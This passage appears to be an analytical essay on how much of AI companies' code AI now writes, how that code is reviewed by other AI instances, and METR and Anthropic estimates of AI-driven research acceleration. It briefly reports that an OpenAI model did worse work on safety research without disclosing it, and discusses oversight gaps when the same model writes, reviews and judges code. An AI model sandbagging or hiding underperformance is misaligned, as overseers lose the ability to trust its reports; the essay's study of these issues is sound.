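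Brockman had used the same two numbers earlier that month to describe something different. When Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* what had happened in December 2025, he said new models had gone from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". As an example, he described a website he had been asking AI models to build for years as a test. Getting it right took about four hours and a series of prompts during 2025, but only one prompt in December.

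An agent's share of tasks can be very different from its share of code. In another invented case, an agent makes nine fixes of 20 lines each and an engineer writes one feature of 820 lines. The agent has done 90% of the tasks and written 18% of the code. Brockman may well believe that both shares rose from about 20% to about 80%, but more likely he was giving a round impression of a large change and had no particular count in mind.

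When an interviewer on the Knowledge Project podcast asked Brockman directly about OpenAI's own code in late April, he gave no percentage. He replied that "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI, according to the podcast's own page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, which was an admission that he did not have a measurement. The Next Web took this as a sign that the 80% might describe how often AI was involved in some way, such as completing a line or drafting something that a person then revised, rather than how many of the lines it wrote. The remark fits that reading, but it fits equally well if AI writes so much of the company's code that nobody bothers to track the rest.

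Later summaries left out the uncertainty. *RSI Is the New AGI* compared his statement with Anthropic's and called the two percentages similar, although one came from a count of merged lines and the other from a conversation.

In September 2026, OpenAI published detailed measurements of how its researchers use agents, but it did not say what share of its code was written by AI. It reported that the researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. It explained that the amount of code is relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it is related to research progress. That is a reasonable ground for preferring other measures, but without a figure from OpenAI, outsiders cannot compare the two companies' shares of AI-written code.

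OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex accounts for more than 85% of the average OpenAI worker's AI output. This figure compares Codex with the company's other AI tools, chiefly ChatGPT, and leaves out whatever people write themselves. It could easily be mistaken for the missing figure, the share of OpenAI's code that is AI-written. An employee who typed nearly all their own code and asked Codex for the rest could have a Codex share of 100%.

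The 80% figure is not a finding about OpenAI's codebase, but an AI-written share of 80% or more there is quite plausible. OpenAI had already said that Codex was generating over 90% of the Codex app's code, and its researchers have tools similar to those at Anthropic.

### Other companies

Cherny predicted in January 2026 that most of the industry would have similar numbers within months, though some companies would take longer. Google was fairly close by 22 April 2026, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported the figures and noted that the share for the industry as a whole remained unmeasured.

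Google's two numbers are close to those for Anthropic, where Greenblatt put the share at about 50% in October 2025 and the company's own count for May 2026 was over 80%. The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt's figure is an estimate and the two companies may count differently. But Google seems to have moved almost as fast as Anthropic, despite being a far larger and older company with an enormous existing codebase. A week before the Axios column, high AI-written shares were already not limited to Anthropic and OpenAI.

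Older figures are much lower. Nolan's January article cited about 30% at Microsoft, a figure its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave in April 2025, and a similar figure at Salesforce. It also cited a study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (named blocks of code in the Python programming language) from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nadella's figure predates most of the agents that engineers now use, so it is a poor guide to Microsoft in 2026.

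Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated from memory that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That definition is broader than Anthropic's because it includes code that a person wrote with a lot of help from AI. By Anthropic's definition the share would presumably have been lower, so the gap between ordinary programmers and the leading AI companies in 2025 was larger than a direct comparison of the percentages would show.

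Anthropic's measurement supports a narrower version of the Axios claim. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and probably 90% or more of the code its engineers would once have typed. "Pretty much 100%" is true of Cherny and, by Krieger's account, of most product teams, and it could be true of the whole company if the count includes every script. The evidence for OpenAI shows that some people and teams have stopped writing code by hand, and that the company's president believes AI now writes most of the code.

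## How good is the code, and who checks it?

A company could reach any of these percentages with bad code. In its June report, Anthropic says "good code" can mean that the code works or that another engineer can understand it and build on it. A program can work but still be hard to build on. For example, it might convert dollars to euros correctly every time but have the exchange rate typed into forty files, so an engineer who later changes the rate will probably miss one.

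Anthropic has measurements for the first meaning, but mostly its own staff's opinions for the second.

### Does it work?

The main measurement is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Anthropic reported a rate of 76% for May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so only about one such session in four had succeeded in late 2025. Anthropic's staff have also been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often for a year. The company concludes, without qualification, that "Claude writes code that works."

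Another Claude judged whether each session had succeeded without correction. If it was too lenient, the 76% is too high, but so is the earlier 26%. Leniency therefore can't explain the rise unless the judge became more lenient or newer models got better at making poor work look finished.

The fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from engineers running more agents at once and paying less attention to each. An engineer running six agents may miss a mistake they would have noticed while watching one, and the judge may then count that session as a success. Anthropic warns only that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term.

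The true rate may well be below 76% for these reasons, but they are unlikely to explain a near-tripling in six months. Models have also improved sharply on tests that no model grades. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report and the code of an open-source project, and its fix has to pass the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

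### Can another engineer build on it?

Anthropic reports that many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good. It expects Claude's code to be better within the year. It says staff do not fully agree, but a highlighted summary beside the passage omits this and presents it as a fact that the two are equally good. Anthropic doesn't explain how it gathered these opinions or what code people were comparing.

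The comparison is also getting harder to make, because new human-written code is becoming rare at Anthropic and Claude is often the next to work on a file. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That is normal for a large codebase, but in the past somebody usually knew each part well because they had written it. Engineers without that knowledge depend on an agent to explain the code as well as change it. One Anthropic employee in the June report described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

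Research from outside the company is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI's help than code written without it. Both studies seem to involve less AI use than a codebase that agents write almost entirely.

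### Claude reviews Claude

Writing code used to take longer than checking it. Once agents could write a change in minutes, people could not read the changes as fast as they arrived, and by June Anthropic was describing human review as a new bottleneck.

In an October post about its source control system, which stores every version of the code and combines people's changes, Anthropic (2026) reported merging about 2,500 changes a day on average in May and over 30,000 a day by September. If a person spent five minutes reading each change, reading a day's changes would have taken 26 people working full time in May and more than 300 in September.

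The growth is probably less steep than those two figures suggest. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which peaks at 30,401 on 9 September and shows about 17,000 a day earlier that month. Anthropic seems to have compared one of its busiest days with a monthly average. If 17,000 is used instead, the rise since May is about sevenfold. Over the same summer, the company replaced pull requests with a new kind of change request, which may not be the same size. Even a sevenfold rise in four months is far more than human reviewers could review.

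Anthropic responded by having Claude check every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it is merged. To test this reviewer, the company looked back at the bugs that had caused past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they went live.

That is a good result on a hard test, since these bugs had already got past whatever checks the company had at the time. It is still far short of the "pretty much every bug" that Cherny claimed for the automated reviewers that summer, although he was presumably including easy bugs. Anthropic does not give the number of false alarms, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every change as dangerous would catch all of the bugs and still be useless.

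*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that once automated reviews were thorough and covered most of the code, the team began looking for the least human review time that would not increase reverts or incidents. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the resulting process as several layers of automatic checks and AI review, with human approval depending on the risk of the change.

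In June, Cherny had said that a person still approved the code after Claude's review. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, states that every pull request has a named human owner and every change needs approval, but it doesn't state that a person has to give that approval. The owner is responsible if a change goes wrong, but may not have read the change.

Anthropic now sells a similar arrangement to customers. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports that the service launched as a beta in November and lets agents review, fix and approve pull requests. Anthropic warns customers that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

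### When the writer, the reviewer and the judge are the same model

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, reviews it, and judges whether the session that produced it succeeded. The review works well for slips, such as a forgotten special case, because a fresh copy of the model reads the code without the distractions of having written it.

Using Claude to check Claude's code works less well for mistakes that come from how the model understands the task. If Claude tends to misread an ambiguous instruction, a second Claude may misread it the same way and approve the code, and a third may record the result as a success.

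Suppose each reviewer catches a third of the bugs in a change, and is as likely to catch a bug the others missed as any other bug. Two reviewers together then catch 56% of the bugs, and three catch 70%. If all three miss the same bugs, the total stays at 33%.

InfoQ describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. On the optimistic assumption, fifty rounds would leave fewer than two bugs in every billion, which is implausibly few. The benefit of the later rounds depends on how much the reviews overlap, which Anthropic's retrospective test can't establish. The company describes the bugs in that test as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result may not apply to Claude's own mistakes.

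Repeated review can also produce work that isn't worth doing. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of building its new source control system, in which reviewers were told to attack the code and find flaws. Anthropic called this "incredibly effective in many ways" but said it could be "myopic", and engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to guard against hypothetical problems. Willison has had the same experience in his own projects, where he often has Claude and OpenAI's GPT models criticise each other's work. Models from two companies probably miss some of the same flaws because they learned from much of the same text, but fewer than two copies of one model would.

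A shared blind spot is unintentional, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

The best protection is evidence that does not come from a model's opinion, such as a failed test or a service outage, so the Claude Code team was sensible to use reverts and incidents as its limits. However, both reveal problems late, and neither measures whether the code will be easy to change in two years.

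### Too many tests to run

Automatic tests are the main check that does not depend on anybody's judgement, and agents have overloaded them too. The simplest approach is to run every test on every change, but then a company with ten times as many changes and twice as many tests needs twenty times as many test runs. Agents add still more runs because they often submit the same change several times.

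Large companies therefore use test impact analysis, which means running only the tests that a change could affect. Selecting too many tests makes the queue grow, while selecting too few can let a bug reach users because the test that would have caught it was skipped.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reported that continuous integration jobs had increased 25-fold in six months. The company patched its test selection service three times before it found a solution that lasted. Storing the code also became a problem. According to Willison, Anthropic's test machines were fetching copies of the code about 25 million times a day, and in five months a team of seven replaced Git, the source control system most programmers use, with its own system. Anthropic now considers these systems the bottleneck, rather than writing code.

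Malhotra's article gives an example of what can go wrong. At ten one evening, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. A test that doesn't run can't fail, so changes to the service could have looked safe without being checked. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch for part of the software. It advised that turning the flag off would be safe, the colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the problem was gone. A person had noticed the gap, and Claude then did an investigation that Malhotra says would once have begun with an hour at his laptop.

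Claude is now the first to respond whenever Anthropic's testing systems fail. Half of its first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and it has sometimes identified the cause within four. Malhotra writes that Claude isn't always right the first time, but also that it has corrected him. In its log of lessons from past incidents, Claude noted that he had made an assumption from a settings file before looking at the data.

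### The complaints of spring 2026

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, which makes the tool a natural place to look for the effects of AI-written code. Its users were unhappy in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

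The complaints were justified. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes, which affected Claude Code, the file-management agent Cowork and a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the changes were unrelated and reached different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

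Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, emphasises that the problems were in the harness, not the models. He singles out a change Anthropic released on 26 March, which was meant to make old sessions resume faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

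Claude may have written the faulty lines, given its share of the code, but the known causes do not establish this. Programmers made similar mistakes long before AI, and a person could easily have made this one. The episode is better evidence about checking. Nothing crashed, and a slightly more forgetful assistant still produces plausible answers, so an ordinary pass-or-fail test could easily miss the fault. Users noticed a problem, and Anthropic then needed weeks to find the cause.

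### A company that doubled its output

The best outside evidence on quality comes from a study by He and colleagues of a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

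The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, which makes it a useful comparison for Anthropic. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use of the tools. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started in 2022 or later, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

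The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 in April 2026.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
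|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold, and the number approved without comment had nearly tripled. The records do not show whether those who approved without comment had read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

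He and colleagues looked for signs that the much lower scrutiny per change was letting more bad code through, and found very few. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but pull requests per developer rose by 1.8 times. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository than a new feature.

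Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than other work. The developers may have been clearing old bugs that nobody had had time to fix, as Claude did with Anthropic's 800 fixes, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and developers may have given the AI the safer changes. The data also don't cover service failures or how hard the code has become to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may do worse.

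AI review has not removed the pressure on people elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) is based on a survey and interviews with developers, only 1% of whom had never used AI in review. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. One reason may be that it creates more to read, as 89% said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid.

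Human review has also declined in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. Among those the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already getting less review than other people's in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

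## How much faster does the work go?

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer's pull requests doubled in a little over a year. Anthropic reports a much steeper rise in its own engineers' output, but neither number measures how much sooner the next AI model will be ready.

Suppose an engineer merges eight times as much code as before. The engineer might get only two or three times as much done overall, because much of the job isn't coding. The company's research might go one and a half times as fast, because researchers have to wait for chips to test new ideas. Its models might still improve at twice the old pace, because the company has also bought more chips. These four quantities are lines of code per engineer, researcher uplift (how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it), AI R&D acceleration (how many times faster AI progress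 goes because of AI) and the pace at which the models improve. Estimating one from another requires assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

### Eight times as many lines

Lines of code are the easiest of these to measure. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the report's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The choice of baseline matters because output per engineer was flat through 2024 and then climbed during 2025. In a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa puts output at 2.5 times its earlier level by the last quarter of 2025. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

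If output rose steadily through 2025, the average for 2021 to 2025 would be about 1.15 times the 2024 level. An eightfold rise over 2024 would then be a sevenfold rise over that average, so the choice of baseline matters little. Most of the increase is recent. Kwa gives output as 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. But an agent may still write 200 lines where a person would have written 100, whether or not the extra lines are useful.

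### What the staff think

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extra work such as the 800 fixes that nobody would otherwise have made. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower" but called the overall claim plausible.

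Respondents may have meant different things by four times the output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Greenblatt, whose estimate of Anthropic's AI-written share proved fairly accurate, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. A researcher who had run four times as many experiments that month could honestly have answered "four" without believing that AI met the strict definition.

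People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly selected which of a set of tasks open-source developers could use AI for. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. Kwa puts the speed-up they believed in at about 20%. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, but the developer believed it had taken a little over 80.

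The slowdown result is now out of date, since those developers used much weaker models and some had little practice with them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI does speed developers up. According to Kwa, the people METR surveyed reported a roughly twofold uplift, but METR could not measure it with another randomised trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. Their unwillingness suggests that AI was helping them, but it leaves researchers with weaker methods. One of these, listed among METR's *Notes*, uses 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to set an upper limit on the gain.

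The error in the 2025 trial remains a reason to distrust surveys, and Anthropic cites METR's research to explain why its own poll's estimates may be too high. To answer such a survey, people have to imagine doing months of work by hand. They can easily picture the hours saved on typing and forget the time spent reading and correcting code and waiting for agents.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, in a May 2026 review of one section of the company's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey behind this argument had too few respondents, questions that were too coarse, and a framing that could sway the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on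 the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on non-public material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR also objected that Anthropic had argued mainly about whether AI could do all of the research, and had overlooked that AI might speed it up a great deal long before then. This objection matters more for the question of speed.

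### When only half the job gets faster

Faster coding does not speed up the whole job by the same factor. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose coding takes five hours of a ten-hour job and becomes ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour, but the other work still takes five hours, so the job takes 5.5 hours and goes 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. If coding had taken eight of the ten hours, the same tenfold improvement would make the job 3.6 times faster.

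Anthropic says it has already run into this, with human review as one bottleneck. Its staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Applying Amdahl's law this way, though, assumes that every job needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. An engineer who kept to those proportions would finish 1.8 times as many jobs and write 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must be using code differently, for instance by building a tool to answer a question they would once have thought through or left unanswered. Some of that extra code is useful, so the gain could be larger than the law allows, but it is hard to estimate how useful the code is.

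### Kwa's estimate

Kwa treats research as a product of two ingredients: code, and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The calculation uses a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas. If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on coding, their code output has since grown M times, and their other output has stayed the same, then the uplift U is:

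U = M^β

Kwa assumes β is 0.5 and M is 8, so research increases by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Each doubling of the code multiplies the research by 1.41, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

The answer depends a good deal on β. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this fraction but keeps it at one half throughout, roughly the median of what people said was reasonable when Kwa asked them. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, it is 1.7. The note's headline result of more than 2 therefore applies only to people who used to code for more than a third of their working time, which probably includes most engineers but perhaps not every researcher.

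The answer depends very little on how easily code can replace other work. Kwa measures this ease with the "elasticity of substitution", which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. It is low if code and other work are like left and right shoes, because more code is then nearly useless without more of everything else. It is high if they are like butter and margarine, because a researcher can then use more of whichever is easier to produce. Kwa works out what must have happened, at each value of the elasticity, for code output to rise eightfold.

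| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times faster | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times faster | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times faster | 83% | 2.91 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would spend less of their time coding, because more code alone helps them little. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they would need coding to be 23 times faster, and they would gain mostly from the hours freed for other work. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend nearly all day coding, so they could produce the same amount of code with a speed-up of about five. They would get more value from each extra line but have much less time for anything else, and these two effects almost cancel out.

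They cancel out so closely only because Anthropic's code output rose by a factor of 8, which happens to be near e² (about 7.4), the factor at which the elasticity has the least effect. If output had risen threefold, the same three elasticities would have given uplifts between 1.6 and 1.9, a proportional spread about three times as wide.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

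### Why it could be less than two

All of these results treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1. When Kwa also allows for AI helping less with important code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.

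Kwa doubts that wordiness distorts the count by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the next models did not seem much wordier. So most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times must have another cause.

The cause could be code that does something new but not very useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching an agent's progress and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have done these by hand. If, of every eight lines an engineer now merges, three are as valuable as the old ones and five are worth a tenth as much, the eight are worth 3.5 old lines and the uplift is 1.9. People may also write more code than the research needs because working with agents is fun.

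Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2.

Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5. Kwa states in the note that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Two weeks later, METR (2026) was more cautious. In a paper on measuring what agents can do, it mentions the eightfold rise but warns that translating code output into research productivity is difficult.

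A central estimate of 2.5 seems reasonable for mid-2026, but it depends on the fraction of time people used to spend coding and on the value of the extra code. Anthropic could measure the first by asking staff how they divide their time, and the second by checking how much of the new code anybody still uses a few months later.

### From one researcher to the whole company

An uplift of 2.5 or more seems to conflict with the system card Anthropic published in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. In it, the company put the effect of AI "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. Kwa points out that this refers to AI R&D acceleration, which also depends on computing power. When researchers work twice as fast, they have twice as many ideas to test, but the company doesn't have twice as many chips to run the tests.

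Greenblatt has suggested that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. To double the pace, researchers would need an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's figure and Anthropic's statement can therefore both be true.

The figures fit Anthropic's statement even better when the dates match. In the first quarter of 2026, just before the statement, code output was 5.8 times the old level rather than 8. By Kwa's method, that is an uplift of 2.4, which Greenblatt's formula converts to an acceleration of about 1.6. The staff poll fits less well. Its uplift of four would give an acceleration of 2.1, but Anthropic said it was well short of a doubling. Either the company heavily discounted its employees' answers or it used a different method, which Kwa notes it has not published.

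Even 1.77 may be too high. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the same formula as applying to software progress, meaning better methods of building and training a model. Models also improve because companies train them on more chips, which faster researchers do not produce. If software and chips each provided half of the improvement before, making software progress 1.77 times faster would make overall progress only about 1.4 times faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-times speed-up in engineering makes AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods are only one source of better models.

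### METR goes inside Anthropic

These estimates are all attempts to work out from what people do how fast the models must be improving. In the autumn of 2026, METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models had improved, then asked how much of the change was due to AI.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also let METR see data on training, computing power and headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the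 company.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models raised the estimate, since Mowshowitz reports that an earlier one by Anthropic was about 1.7.

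METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some did not share it.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

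Another measure gives a similar result, though. According to Anthropic's June report, the length of software tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling every four. That is 1.75 times as fast, and the measure covers the whole industry.

Both measures use tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve faster on these than on ordinary work. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but it left out METR's important qualifier, "on well-specified tasks".

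### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would be 1.2 without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, not 2. That is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas, although the agreement may be partly luck, since they used data from several months earlier.

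Anthropic's own estimate had also risen since April. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

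Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80%. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial reason and may be a good safety reason too, but readers have to take the most important step in the reasoning on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

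METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A better kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without AI's help.

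Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips companies use for experiments before a big training run. If AI gives researchers more ideas to test, companies have a strong reason to buy more chips for testing. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computing power doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain and the chips for the rest. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra chips are included.

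How much of the speedup to credit to AI rather than chips depends partly on how the credit is counted. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use them, AI deserves some of the credit for the speedup from the chips. But Tadepalli's point matters in practice, because a company whose faster research depends on more chips will slow down again if it can't get them, and a government could slow it down by limiting the chips.

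The objection also changes what the doubled pace implies about individual researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to increase researchers' labour to double the pace of progress. Better software is only one source of better models, so software progress must be going two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Useful ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at an uplift of about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

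However, if computing power for experiments grew as fast as labour, a two- to threefold increase in each would produce the same software progress, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers with an uplift near Kwa's 2.5 could then account for most of what METR measured. Data on how fast Anthropic's experimental computing power grew would help to decide between the two accounts, but they are not public.

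Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who by November estimated their uplift at around twelve. The same kind of estimate proved unreliable in the 2025 trial, so these reports are weak support for any particular number. The rise from four in March to twelve in November is better evidence that uplift increased, because people who exaggerate by the same proportion each time will still report the direction of change correctly.

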